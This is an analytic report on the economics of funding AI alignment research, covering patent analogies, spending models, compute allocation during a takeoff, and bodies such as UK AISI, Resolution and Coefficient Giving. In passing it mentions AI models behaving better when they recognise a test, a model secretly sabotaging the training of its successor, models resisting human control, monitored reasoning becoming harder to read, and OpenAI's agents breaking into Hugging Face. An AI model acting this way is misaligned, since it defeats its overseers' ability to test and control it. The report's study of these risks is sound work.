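The study doesn't separate the effect of patents from the effect of impatience. In a follow-up, *Patents and Research Investments* (2016), Budish, Roin and Williams calculated that each extra year of patent protection would raise research spending by 7 to 24 percent if shorter trials increased spending only by leaving more years of protection. They called that assumption very strong and concluded that, after nearly half a century of work, economists had "essentially no credible empirical evidence" on how patent length affects research.

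Better evidence came a few years later from Gaessler and Wagner's *Patents, Data Exclusivity, and the Development of New Drugs* (2019), which followed 2,788 drug projects whose European patents faced a legal challenge. A company that lost its patent kept some years of protection, because it still had exclusive rights to its trial data for a fixed period after approval. Companies might defend their best drugs harder, which would distort a simple comparison, so Gaessler and Wagner used a partly random influence on the outcome, whether the examiner who had granted the patent also took part in the challenge. Losing one year of protection lowered the chance of approval by about 3.5 percent, against an overall approval rate of 30.5 percent. The effect was largest for companies with many other drugs in development.

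Companies can also extend a drug's protection beyond the 20-year limit by adding patents on its formulation or manufacture. *One product, many patents* (Gupta, 2023) estimates that these patents delay cheap copies by about three years per drug. If drugs with long trials get more of them, the bias against slow research is smaller than it would be under a fixed term. However, Gupta found that the extra protection led to very little new drug development.

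*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs*, which covers trials in the world's poorest countries, claims to contradict the cancer findings directly. It found that companies mainly sponsored work on breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, and patients with three of these often live a long time. But these are also some of the most common cancers, and Budish and colleagues claim that companies run fewer trials for longer-lived patients when the number of patients is the same.

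### Alignment research that pays off late

Research on supervising future AI systems is more like cancer prevention than cancer treatment, because it pays off late and success may mean that an accident never happens.

Patents explain much less of the problem in AI. According to surveys described by Jotwell, a website where legal scholars review new research, drug and chemical companies value patents much more than other industries do. AI companies can protect a training method by keeping it secret and using it before their rivals do. Suppose a laboratory's advantage always lasts one year from the day it starts using a method. With δ at 0.95, it keeps only 5 percent of the method's value, but that share is the same whether the research took one year or ten.

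A laboratory could lose its head start if its method leaks during development or its researchers publish along the way, since every rival may then have the method by the time anyone needs it. A longer project leaves more time for this to happen.

A laboratory may also no longer be a leading developer when the research becomes useful. If its managers see a 30 percent chance each year of losing that position, the chance of still holding it after three years is only 34 percent. Society loses much less if the laboratory falls behind, because whichever company is ahead by then can use the research, provided the first laboratory published it or passed it on. Such a laboratory would look impatient to outsiders even if its managers planned carefully for the long term.

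AI moves so fast, however, that "late" may mean two or three years, compared with 18 for the prostate cancer trial. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a benefit two years away is still worth 83 percent of the same benefit today. AI companies also sign large contracts for data centres that will take years to pay off, so they can wait when they expect to collect the return themselves. Delay alone is therefore probably a weaker cause of underinvestment in alignment than in cancer research. It does more harm when some of the return would go to others, or when the company doubts it will ever need the method.

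### Could an accepted measure attract private money?

Budish and colleagues considered three remedies for cancer research: starting the patent term when a drug reaches the market, subsidising slow projects, and accepting more surrogate endpoints. Changing patents would do little in the AI industry, which hardly relies on them, but the other two could still work. An accepted early measure of alignment would serve as a surrogate endpoint, letting a company show customers or regulators that its research had succeeded before the systems it was meant for are built.

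Benchmarks already attract research in this way. The ten alignment failures that Anthropic's agents worked on in August 2026 are a little like blood cancers because public benchmarks gave a quick measure of success. A new benchmark for a neglected danger might attract human researchers and agents. But if the supply of chips is fixed, some of that effort would come from work on dangers that nobody can measure yet.

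Drug companies have shown little interest in paying to prove that a surrogate endpoint works. Once regulators accept one, every competitor can use it. The Framingham Heart Study, which the US government funded over several decades, linked blood pressure and cholesterol to heart disease. Companies then used these measures to win approval for statins and other heart drugs.

Osteoporosis is a more recent case. Trials that wait for patients to break bones often cost more than $500 million, while trials that measure bone density might cost less than $100 million. A group of academics spent 12 years persuading US regulators to accept bone density as a substitute, and the regulators agreed in December 2025. The Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* reports that the group had only about $2 million in total. The data it needed already existed, but much of the time went on finding records scattered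 among companies and negotiating to use them. Companies that owned the technology for measuring liver stiffness did pay to validate that test. A company that sells AI safety tests might have a similar reason to prove that its own test works.

A bad measure can also do harm. Fluoride treatment made bones denser but more brittle, so it did not reduce fractures. In 2021, US regulators approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain, even though large trials of other treatments had already shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow the disease. The manufacturer later withdrew the drug. Even a good measure may work for only one disease. The Institute for Progress notes that the time before a tumour grows again predicts survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer.

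Alignment benchmarks have all these weaknesses, and an AI model may also behave better when it recognises a test, whereas a patient's blood count doesn't improve because a doctor is measuring it. Companies can also train a model until it passes a particular benchmark, as competitors for a prize might, without reducing the danger the benchmark was meant to detect.

Medical researchers check a surrogate endpoint by comparing many trials to see whether the treatments that improved the measure most also helped patients most. The bone density group pooled about 50 trials with more than 150,000 participants, enough of whom broke bones to show the connection between density and fractures. AI companies could try something similar for common failures, such as chatbots inventing facts, by pooling their records of how different models behaved in tests and with customers. They would face the same problem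 of records scattered among competitors.

No such records exist for a failure that has never happened, like a model secretly sabotaging the training of its successor. Researchers have only artificial tests. Until they can show that good behaviour in those tests carries over to real use, companies and regulators would be unwise to treat a good score as proof that the danger has fallen.

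## Two calculations of how much safety research is enough

Few economists have tried to estimate how much spending on AI safety would be enough. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) estimated what share of its income a country should spend to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. Gan assumed a fixed sacrifice by a laboratory's customers and calculated how much safety it could provide.

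### What a 1 percent risk is worth

US agencies that write safety rules value a life at about $10 million. The figure comes from what people would pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US GDP per person.

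Jones, an economist at Stanford, compares this with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He uses the comparison to show that societies make sacrifices on this scale, not to argue that 4 percent was the right amount.

$100,000 for each of 340 million Americans comes to $34 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so the same 1 percent risk would cost it only $10 billion on average.

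To find the best level of spending, Jones compares the cost of spending a little more with the lives it would save. Let s be the share of income that people spend on reducing the risk. At the best choice,

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here δ is the risk, and v is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. The effectiveness of spending is η, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones takes δ to be 1 percent. With a life worth $10 million and consumption of $56,000 a year, v is about 180. He thinks η is plausibly at least 0.01, so that 1 percent more spending would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.9999 percent. The right-hand side is then

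0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018,

which means spending about 1.8 percent of GDP.

In the full model, each additional dollar removes less risk than the one before. Jones's baseline assumes a 1 percent risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

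That result counts only people now alive. Adding one future generation as large as today's raises it to 29.5 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, again counting only living people. The average was 8.1 percent of GDP, though a third of the simulations gave zero, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending to prevent catastrophes, even without special concern for the distant future.

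### Ten years of spending

Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year looks too high on Jones's own assumptions. Over ten years, it adds up to 158 percent of a year's GDP. He values removing the entire 1 percent risk at about 120 percent of a year's GDP, after allowing for people being ten years older when the danger arrives. The spending removes only a third of the risk, which is worth about 40 percent of a year's GDP.

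The cause seems to be that the March 2025 version of the paper mixes up years and decades. Its equation compares the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of one year. With all ten years of costs included, the first dollar buys only about 42 cents of benefit, so the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero. If the spending lasts a decade, the simpler formula needs the same correction, which lowers its 1.8 percent to 0.18 percent a year.

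Heavy spending still makes sense if the risk is greater. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. With costs corrected, a 5 percent risk justifies spending 8.3 percent of GDP a year, and a 10 percent risk justifies 15.8 percent. If people care about one future generation, even a 1 percent risk would justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year.

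The price of safety matters as much as the size of the risk. A year of US GDP, roughly $29 trillion, is a lot to pay for removing a quarter of the risk. The table varies that price and keeps Jones's other assumptions. It includes all ten years of costs and counts only people now alive.

| Cost of halving the removable risk | Best yearly spending if the risk is 1% | Best yearly spending if the risk is 5% |
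|---|---|---|
| $29 trillion | Nothing | $2.4 trillion |
| $2.9 trillion | $590 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| $290 billion | $160 billion | $220 billion |
| $29 billion | $25 billion | $32 billion |

In the middle column, cheaper safety first makes spending worthwhile and then reduces how much is needed, because less money finishes the job.

### Is safety underfunded a thousandfold?

*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post by Impatient_Longtermist (2025), greatly simplified Jones's paper to claim that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much on AI safety as the whole world was spending. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) The post took Jones's range to be $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year and divided it by its figure for global spending in 2024, "just over $100m". It described this range as 1 to 8 percent of GDP, but 8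 percent would be about $2.3 trillion.

The $100 million figure was too low even for 2024. Coefficient Giving, a single philanthropic funder, committed $168 million that year to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026.

The best source on total funding is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which lists how much each of 13 organisations expects to give this year. The amounts add up to about $1.85 billion, but some of this money appears twice because the funders give to one another. Some of it will also pay for several years of work, or for things other than alignment research, such as protection against engineered diseases.

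Companies also fund safety research themselves. Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to a chart published alongside *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026). If 6 percent of that went to safety, Anthropic was spending about $1.2 billion a year on it, which matches the earlier estimate from its compute spending. A reasonable total for 2026 is therefore around $3 billion, excluding safety research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and most government spending.

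If current spending is $3 billion rather than $100 million, the forum's multiple falls to between about 100 and 500. But its estimate of the right amount, $290 billion to $1.5 trillion, is no more reliable than the old spending figure. Some amounts in the table above imply no shortfall from $3 billion, while the largest is 800 times as much. If the risk is 1 percent and halving the removable part costs $29 billion, the right amount is about eight times current spending. The claim that the gap is "more than a thousandfold" is unsupported, but a large gap is quite possible.

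A reader of the post raised a different objection, that some charities in poor countries can save a life for about $5,000, far less than $10 million. This matters to a donor choosing where to give. But Jones was asking how much Americans should be willing to pay to protect themselves, and $10 million is the usual figure for that question.

### When researchers are scarcer than money

Even if the best level of spending is a hundred times today's, a hundredfold increase next year wouldn't buy a hundred times as much research. Suppose that research output depends on money and skilled people in this invented way:

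output ∝ money^0.3 × people^0.7.

Spending a hundred times as much money with the same people produces only four times the output. Jones's model includes diminishing returns to total spending, but no limit on how quickly a country can start spending the money well.

Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects in AI safety and biosecurity than people to work on them, and that its own staff time is the main limit on its impact. *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for its AI teams, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years but depend on a tiny number of advisers to find projects. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Recruiting is a reason to stress the shortage, but the organisation's behaviour fits the claim. It has shortened its investigations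 and now usually needs only one person besides the lead investigator to approve a grant. It approved $10 million for a new institute for mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation.

Faster decisions may be worse, but Coefficient Giving defends them by arguing that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more than money in two years.

Small projects still seem to be short of money. Manifund reports that a funding round called grantmaking.ai received 581 applications in 2026. Reviewers endorsed 91, but the round's $1 million covered only 33 projects.

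AI agents could make research funding more productive, because a laboratory can buy computing power much faster than it can train researchers. If the two exponents in the example were swapped, a budget 100 times as large would produce 25 times the output instead of four times. This would apply mainly to work that can be scored reliably, since skilled people still need to check other work.

### Should customers give up the chips?

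A laboratory that gives more compute to safety research has to take it from customers, who get less service, or from capabilities research, which slows down. In Gan's model, a laboratory running at full speed gives 50 percent of its compute to capabilities research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Its total compute doubles every six months during an 18-month takeoff, the period in which its AI goes from automating programming to outdoing the best human experts.

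A regulator wants to minimize the chance of a catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake the laboratory.

The value of services rises with the square root of the compute behind them. If customers' share falls from 45 to 35.2 percent, they keep

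√(35.2/45) = 0.885

of the value, so the 11.5 percent limit is used up. Safety's share rises from 5 to 14.8 percent.

Giving safety research more compute delays new models only if the compute comes from capabilities research rather than from customers. The delay gives safety researchers more time to learn before each dangerous stage, but it also keeps the laboratory at each stage longer, so there are more chances for something to go wrong. In Gan's baseline the extra learning matters more, so a chip taken from capabilities research reduces danger by 25 percent more than one taken from customers.

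That delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the chips that capabilities research will no longer need once the takeoff ends. If customers can use all of those chips, their share jumps to 95 percent when the takeoff ends. Taking a chip from capabilities research then hurts them 68 percent more than taking one from them directly, which outweighs the 25 percent advantage in safety. If they can never use more than 45 percent, taking the chip from capabilities research hurts them 6 percent less, and capabilities research is the better source.

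The break-even point is where customers could use 63.5 percent of compute after the takeoff. Above that share, the chips for safety should come from customers, and below it, some should also come from capabilities research.

This table shows Gan's results for two starting levels of risk. In the 12-stage plans, the regulator can change how compute is divided as capabilities advance.

| Plan | Catastrophe, starting from 75% | Catastrophe, starting from 25% |
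|---|---|---|
| Constant 14.8% for safety, taken from customers | 58% | 16% |
| 12 stages, taken from customers | 51% | 14% |
| 12 stages, also taken from capabilities research if customers can't use its freed chips | 50% | 13% |

The 12-stage plan halves the danger that builds up over the takeoff, whichever starting level is right. Cutting capabilities research as well adds only about a point to that reduction because the limit on lost services is small. Each further chip taken from customers hurts them more than the last, so the case for also slowing capabilities research grows as customers give up more. If they give up 69 percent of the value of their services, the best plan that takes chips only from them leaves a 30 percent risk. Slowing capabilities research too lowers the risk to 21 percent, even when customers could have used all the freed chips.

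### Why safety work should come early

The 12-stage plan starts with more than a third of all compute in safety and returns to 5 percent by the time capabilities are halfway to the endpoint. As in Gan's racing model, most of the danger comes late, so knowledge gained early protects against more of it. Diverting compute to safety early also gives up less value. By the end of the takeoff, the laboratory has eight times as many chips and its models are ten times as useful, so a tenth of its compute is worth far more to customers than it was at the start.

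The second reason partly depends on how Gan models safety research. In the model, learning depends on the share of compute given to safety, so each chip used for safety adds more knowledge when the laboratory has fewer chips. If learning depended on the number of chips instead, growth in compute would no longer favour starting early, though the other reasons would remain.

Waiting could also be attractive if AI agents become much better at alignment research. In Gan's baseline, better AI makes capabilities research ten times faster by the end of the takeoff, while the productivity of safety research doesn't change. Safety research would deserve a growing amount of compute relative to customers only if its productivity more than tripled during the takeoff, and even that might not be enough. Automated researchers could plausibly improve that much. But laboratories would need to know that the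 later agents were trustworthy, and some of the research that could show this has to be done first.

Some safety research also makes AI more capable. Gan tests a case in which a chip used for safety advances capabilities a fifth as much as a chip used for capabilities research. Under a constant plan, dangerous models arrive slightly sooner, raising the risk of catastrophe from 58.1 to 58.7 percent. Customers also get better models sooner, which partly makes up for what they lost. A regulator who knew this could move more compute to safety without exceeding the limit, lowering the risk to about 53 percent.

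So the overlap that worried Hendrycks and Mazeika helps here, but only because the regulator turns the gain into more safety research. A company racing its rivals could use the gain to move faster instead. A regulator who didn't know about the overlap would also miss most of the benefit. In Gan's tests at this budget, not knowing whether safety work advances capabilities raises risk by up to 5.9 percentage points, while the other uncertainties raise it by at most 0.15 points on their own.

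### Changing the assumptions

Whether extra safety compute should come from customers or capabilities research depends on how much compute capabilities research starts with. If it starts with more than 64 percent, the safety compute should come from capabilities research, even if customers could use all the compute freed by cutting that research. Anthropic may be above that share. According to its accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and Gan concludes that its extra safety compute should come from capabilities research. However, the 73 percent also includes free users, safety work and the company's internal use, so the share for capabilities research could be below 64 percent.

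Gan's answer also depends on the assumption that the value of service to customers grows as a square root. If value levels off faster than that, customers lose little from a delay, and the break-even point can rise above 100 percent. If it does, capabilities research should give up chips no matter how much customers can use. If value levels off more slowly, all the extra compute should come from customer service.

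The fall from 75 to 51 percent depends mostly on how well safety research is assumed to work. Gan based this assumption on one judgment by the AI Futures Project, that requiring companies to show their systems were safe would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treated that as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff. The best plan that takes chips from customers would leave the risk at 58 percent if such a pause lowered it only to 50 percent, and at 43 percent if the pause lowered it to 30 percent.

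In a harsher test, safety research is a quarter as productive but the underlying danger is unchanged. Catastrophe is 98 percent likely at full speed, and giving safety about 14.5 percent of compute throughout lowers this only to 97 percent. Gan's baseline also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff. If the danger continues afterwards at the full rate, the same constant share leaves a 99 percent risk.

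Jones and Gan assume very different prices for safety. In Jones's baseline, $29 trillion removes a quarter of the risk. In Gan's, customers give up about two months of one laboratory's services, and the accumulated danger falls by half. At Anthropic's third-quarter 2026 revenue, two months of services cost customers about $12 billion. Services during a takeoff would be worth much more, and customers may value them above what they pay. But if the services were worth a hundred times $12 billion, Gan's price would still be about 4 percent of Jones's, for a larger reduction in danger.

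Neither price comes from a measurement. Anthropic knows roughly what its agents spent to improve scores on tests for deception, but nobody knows how much a better score lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Gan says that testing the model would require measuring, among other things, how quickly particular safety work reduces the danger that assessors see. A laboratory could start by having its risk assessors estimate the danger from a model before and after each large safety project, and recording the project's cost.

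## Public and philanthropic laboratories: the UK AI Security Institute and Resolution

Governments and charities have started paying for alignment research, mostly through push funding, which means paying in advance through salaries, grants or contracts. Because they don't need to earn the money back, they can fund work that companies find unprofitable. How much this helps depends on what researchers can do without a frontier company's models and chips, and on whether companies cut their own safety research when someone else pays for it.

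### A government laboratory in London

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has recruited more than 100 technical staff. Much of their work is testing companies' models. For example, they check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and they try to break the safeguards that should prevent it.

AISI also does its own research. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist until 2026, recalls in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that when AISI began studying how to contain a model that resists human control, no developer had any defences in place. AISI's researchers therefore simulated defences and then attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors for this purpose.

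AISI's Alignment Team starts from a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. According to its research agenda, the team sketches such an argument for a promising approach, looks for gaps, and tries to turn them into well-defined problems for specialists in existing fields. Irving described a more practical result to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. An AISI paper found that training models to behave consistently could make the written reasoning that people use to monitor them harder to read. A later paper found that lighter training avoided this problem. AISI staff also wrote the paper on hard-to-check alignment work discussed earlier.

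The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) planned to give AISI £66 million in the 2025–26 financial year and £60 million in each of the next four. This money has to cover all of AISI's work, including testing. At 2 percent inflation, the last £60 million budget would buy about 6 percent less than the first, while the companies whose models AISI tests are multiplying their spending.

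### Sixty grants from 800 applications

AISI also funds researchers elsewhere. In July 2025, it launched the Alignment Project, a fund with just over £15 million from governments, charities and companies. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, new partners later raised the total to £27 million. The partners include public bodies in Canada and Australia, the charity Schmidt Sciences, and the companies Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), a fifth of the total, but had no say in which projects were funded.

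Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. Some researchers also got computing power from a pool of cloud credits worth up to £5 million, according to DIGIT, a Scottish technology news site. More than 800 applicants from 42 countries competed for the money. AISI shortlisted 101, helped them improve their plans, and funded 60.

Many of the winners came from outside AI. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Few companies would hire an economic theorist to work on alignment, so the fund probably paid for some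 research that would not have happened otherwise.

AISI planned to open applications for a second round in the summer of 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. AISI does expect to offer other academic grants. A mathematician who moves into alignment on a first grant will need another within a few years, so uncertainty about future funding makes the move less attractive. AISI has also lost several members of the team that ran the fund, including Irving.

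### Resolution's bet on theory

Irving now leads Resolution, a nonprofit laboratory that launched in 2026 under the name Sequent. Coefficient Giving granted it $160 million in July and describes the grant as its largest ever for AI safety. The decision took six weeks from the first conversation.

The grant has a base of $108 million. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The usual risk of push funding is that the funder pays before it knows what it will get. The condition reduces that risk only partly, because a laboratory can hire excellent people and still discover nothing useful.

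Resolution's founders came from AISI's Alignment Team and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies a mathematical theory of learning to neural networks. The lab hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Each research director will run one area, such as the theory of how models learn or methods for supervising systems that know more than people do. The founders don't think any single approach is likely to work, so they want to try many.

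They argue that AI companies mostly wait for a model to misbehave and then fix the problem, which gives little warning of what a much more capable model might do. Irving's best example is debate, a proposed method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides who is right. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than the truth. At OpenAI, Irving hired the researcher Beth Barnes, who tested the method by having people debate physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw in it, and the honest debater could only say that something was probably wrong.

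AI systems could have the same problem, and Irving told 80,000 Hours that nobody has a good solution. Today's models can't keep up a debate for more than a few turns, so experiments on them don't show how much stronger models would argue. A theorist can instead describe those stronger models mathematically and work out which rules would let the honest side win. This takes far less computing power than training a frontier model.

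Resolution wants AI agents to do much of this work. People would choose the questions and definitions, and the agents would look for proofs and counterexamples and run small and medium-sized experiments. Resolution plans no large training runs. Irving expects theory to be easier to automate than experimental research because a proof can be checked step by step. Resolution's founders point to AI's recent success in mathematics, including its refutation of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points.

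A correct proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, so it is weak evidence about the safety of real AI systems if the assumptions describe those systems badly. Resolution acknowledges that its theories will be simplified and plans to test them with experiments. It also isn't confident that automation will work in time, partly because agents are worse than the best human researchers at judging which theorems are worth proving.

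To attract those researchers, Resolution offers much higher pay than nonprofits and universities usually do, though it can't match the shares that frontier companies give their staff. AISI offers less. UK AISI's *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist* notice lists salaries of 65,000 to 145,000 a year, presumably in pounds, for alignment researchers in London. Irving says AISI finds strong junior researchers much easier to hire than senior ones, and pay is probably one reason.

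### A day and a half of computing

Josh You estimates that Anthropic is spending almost $110 million a day on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The table shows how long each outside budget would last at that rate, with pounds converted to dollars at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its gift.

| Outside money | Amount | Time for Anthropic to spend as much on compute |
|---|---|---|
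| The Alignment Project's first round | $36 million | 8 hours |
| AISI's budget for 2026–27 | $80 million | 18 hours |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | $160 million | 35 hours |

Most of Anthropic's compute trains commercial models or serves customers, so its spending on safety research is a fairer comparison. That was estimated earlier at about $1.2 billion a year. If Resolution spent its whole grant over two years, that would be $80 million a year, or about 7 percent as much. Resolution would compare better in theoretical research, since Irving says the companies do hardly any.

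Resolution can't compete on the number of agents. At the hourly costs from Anthropic's two experiments, the entire conditional $52 million would pay for roughly 270 to 1,500 agents running continuously for a year. Anthropic already had about 30,000 in August. Resolution's success therefore depends on asking better questions, or at least different ones.

### Which research needs a frontier company

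When Irving left Google DeepMind for AISI, he thought that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies, a view he now calls "a bad take". Companies have a clear advantage in research that needs full-scale reinforcement learning or complete access to the internals of the strongest models. In *Reflections on AISI*, he argues that people at companies come to see such research as the only kind that matters, partly because of groupthink.

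OpenAI largely agrees with Irving about what outsiders can do. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company is well placed to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, but that companies have no particular advantage in many other areas. OpenAI wants outsiders to explore ideas that would still matter if today's training methods stopped working. Neither is a neutral judge, since Irving has a laboratory to promote and OpenAI was announcing a donation, but they agree on much of the division of labour despite having different interests.

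Outsiders who need the strongest models depend on companies to provide them. AISI tells job applicants that it has priority access to top models, and its links to national security make it easier to trust with dangerous information. Resolution has no such position, and its founders expect companies to hold back some of their best models for long periods and to demand strong security from anyone who wants to use them early. This is one reason they chose to build a single large organisation, which can pay for security once and use it for many projects. Even with that security, a company might not be free to share a model if a government also has a say in the decision.

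That dependence could make outsiders more cautious about criticising the companies. But outsiders are also freer to look for bad news. Unlike an AI company, Resolution has no launch that a bad test result could delay. Its founders say they stayed independent partly because "we might need to yell", and Irving wants to celebrate proving that a method can't work as much as finding one that does. The founders also think safety research at AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets".

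Independent funders can still overlook neglected questions. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with several philanthropists, set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with just over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that shared more than $5 million. Most concern biosecurity, cybersecurity or tests of AI agents, all of which the companies already work on. Resolution worries that urgent problems with current models could narrow its research too.

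### Does outside money replace company money?

A company that can get safety research for free has less reason to pay for it. In the small model from earlier, suppose outside researchers do g units of the same research that the laboratory does, and publish everything. The laboratory still wants a total of aB/p units, so it buys only

q = aB/p − g.

With the earlier numbers, the laboratory buys 10 units if nobody else does any. If outsiders do 6 units, the laboratory cuts its own research to 4, and the total is still 10. The outsiders save the laboratory money but produce no extra safety. If they do 60 units, the laboratory stops its own research, and the total rises by 50, not 60.

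This result assumes that the two kinds of research are perfect substitutes. Outside research that the laboratory would never have paid for doesn't displace any of the laboratory's own work. Outside research could even increase company spending, for example if a new theory of debate made the company's own experiments more useful. A company also needs some researchers of its own to understand and use what others discover, as Cohen and Levinthal argued.

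DSIT estimates that each £1 of public R&D in the UK brings in £2 of private R&D, on average across all kinds of research. Much of that private spending probably comes from companies turning public science into products. A better way to make chatbots reliable might attract private money too, but research on systems that nobody has built yet is less likely to.

Nobody appears to have measured displacement in alignment research. Irving believes companies adjust to what others do. He encourages some of their safety researchers to join governments or nonprofits, and expects the companies to replace part of the lost work. If he is right, these moves increase the total amount of research. But the same reasoning implies that companies would do somewhat less if outsiders took over work they had planned to do.

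Funders can also displace each other's research by hiring the same people. Resolution concedes that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers, and it doesn't plan to train beginners. Several of its first staff came from AISI, so part of the $160 million went to moving researchers from a public laboratory to a private one. Those researchers may achieve more at Resolution because they have more computing power there. Irving says he left AISI for family reasons, so AISI would probably have lost him anyway.

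### Where the money comes from

According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and gives through their foundation, Good Ventures. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety and security, more than the UK government plans to give AISI over the next four years.

Other large funders depend more directly on AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns a big stake in OpenAI. Manifund estimates that the foundation will give $250 million to AI safety and related work in 2026, after giving nothing in 2025. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, most of which is in Anthropic shares.

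Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that this projection assumed both Anthropic and OpenAI would sell shares to the public. Anthropic has since done so. The $40 billion would go to every kind of cause, but if 5 percent went to AI safety, the field would receive $2 billion a year from it, more than all the funders on Manifund's list together expect to give in 2026.

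A fall in AI shares would shrink these budgets. A foundation that owns $10 billion of shares and gives away 5 percent a year can spend $500 million, but only $250 million if the shares halve in value. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week of the November listing, as Thomas Terrats reported in Fortune, though they later recovered. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies now depends on how investors value those companies.

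This link has some advantages. If AI shares fall because progress has slowed, dangerous systems are probably further away and the research is less urgent. If they rise because AI is advancing quickly, donors have more money when they need it most. The worst case is that shares fall for some other reason, such as a price war or a financial crisis, while capabilities keep advancing. Donors can prepare for that by selling some shares early or committing several years of funding in advance. Coefficient recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems.

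Donors who own AI shares also lose money if safety research leads to a delayed launch or a strict new law. The conflict is sharpest for the OpenAI Foundation, because research that discredits an OpenAI model could reduce the foundation's endowment. So far, money from technology fortunes has paid for some scrutiny. Redwood, which Coefficient funds, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had asked for that investigation, so it doesn't show what donors would do about research that a company wanted to stop.

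### Three people and $140 million

However much donors give, they need staff to decide who gets the money. In 2025, Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team had three grant investigators and gave out more than $140 million, or about $47 million per investigator, up from a total of $40 million the year before. Mendel (2025), in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, says the team had tripled both its staff and its grants in a year, and thinks the money did about as much good per dollar as before.

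Coefficient Giving wrote in a job notice from that time, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, that the team had to "aggressively triage" promising proposals because it lacked staff to investigate them. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, also saw Coefficient reject or delay proposals that seemed good enough to fund. He guesses that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this work full-time, a rough estimate that took him 20 minutes.

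Besides choosing between applications, grantmakers can encourage larger projects. One researcher asked Mendel for $10,000 of computing power for an experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave him and a colleague $1 million to try something more ambitious, and they founded Theorem, a company that uses mathematical proof to check software. Hazell cites a 2019 grant of $250,000 to a small student summer programme that became MATS, now one of the main training programmes for AI safety researchers. Grantmakers chose both success stories for posts that encourage people to apply for jobs with them.

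Some readers of Coefficient's recruitment post *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* suspect that the shortage of grantmakers is avoidable. One pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by the investor Jaan Tallinn, hires knowledgeable people for a month or two to hand out millions of dollars. If this works, Coefficient could do the same. The post's author replied that finding founders for new organisations takes much longer than answering applications, and that some groups lack money because they don't want to depend too heavily on Coefficient. The difficulty of finding founders doesn't explain why good applications have to wait.

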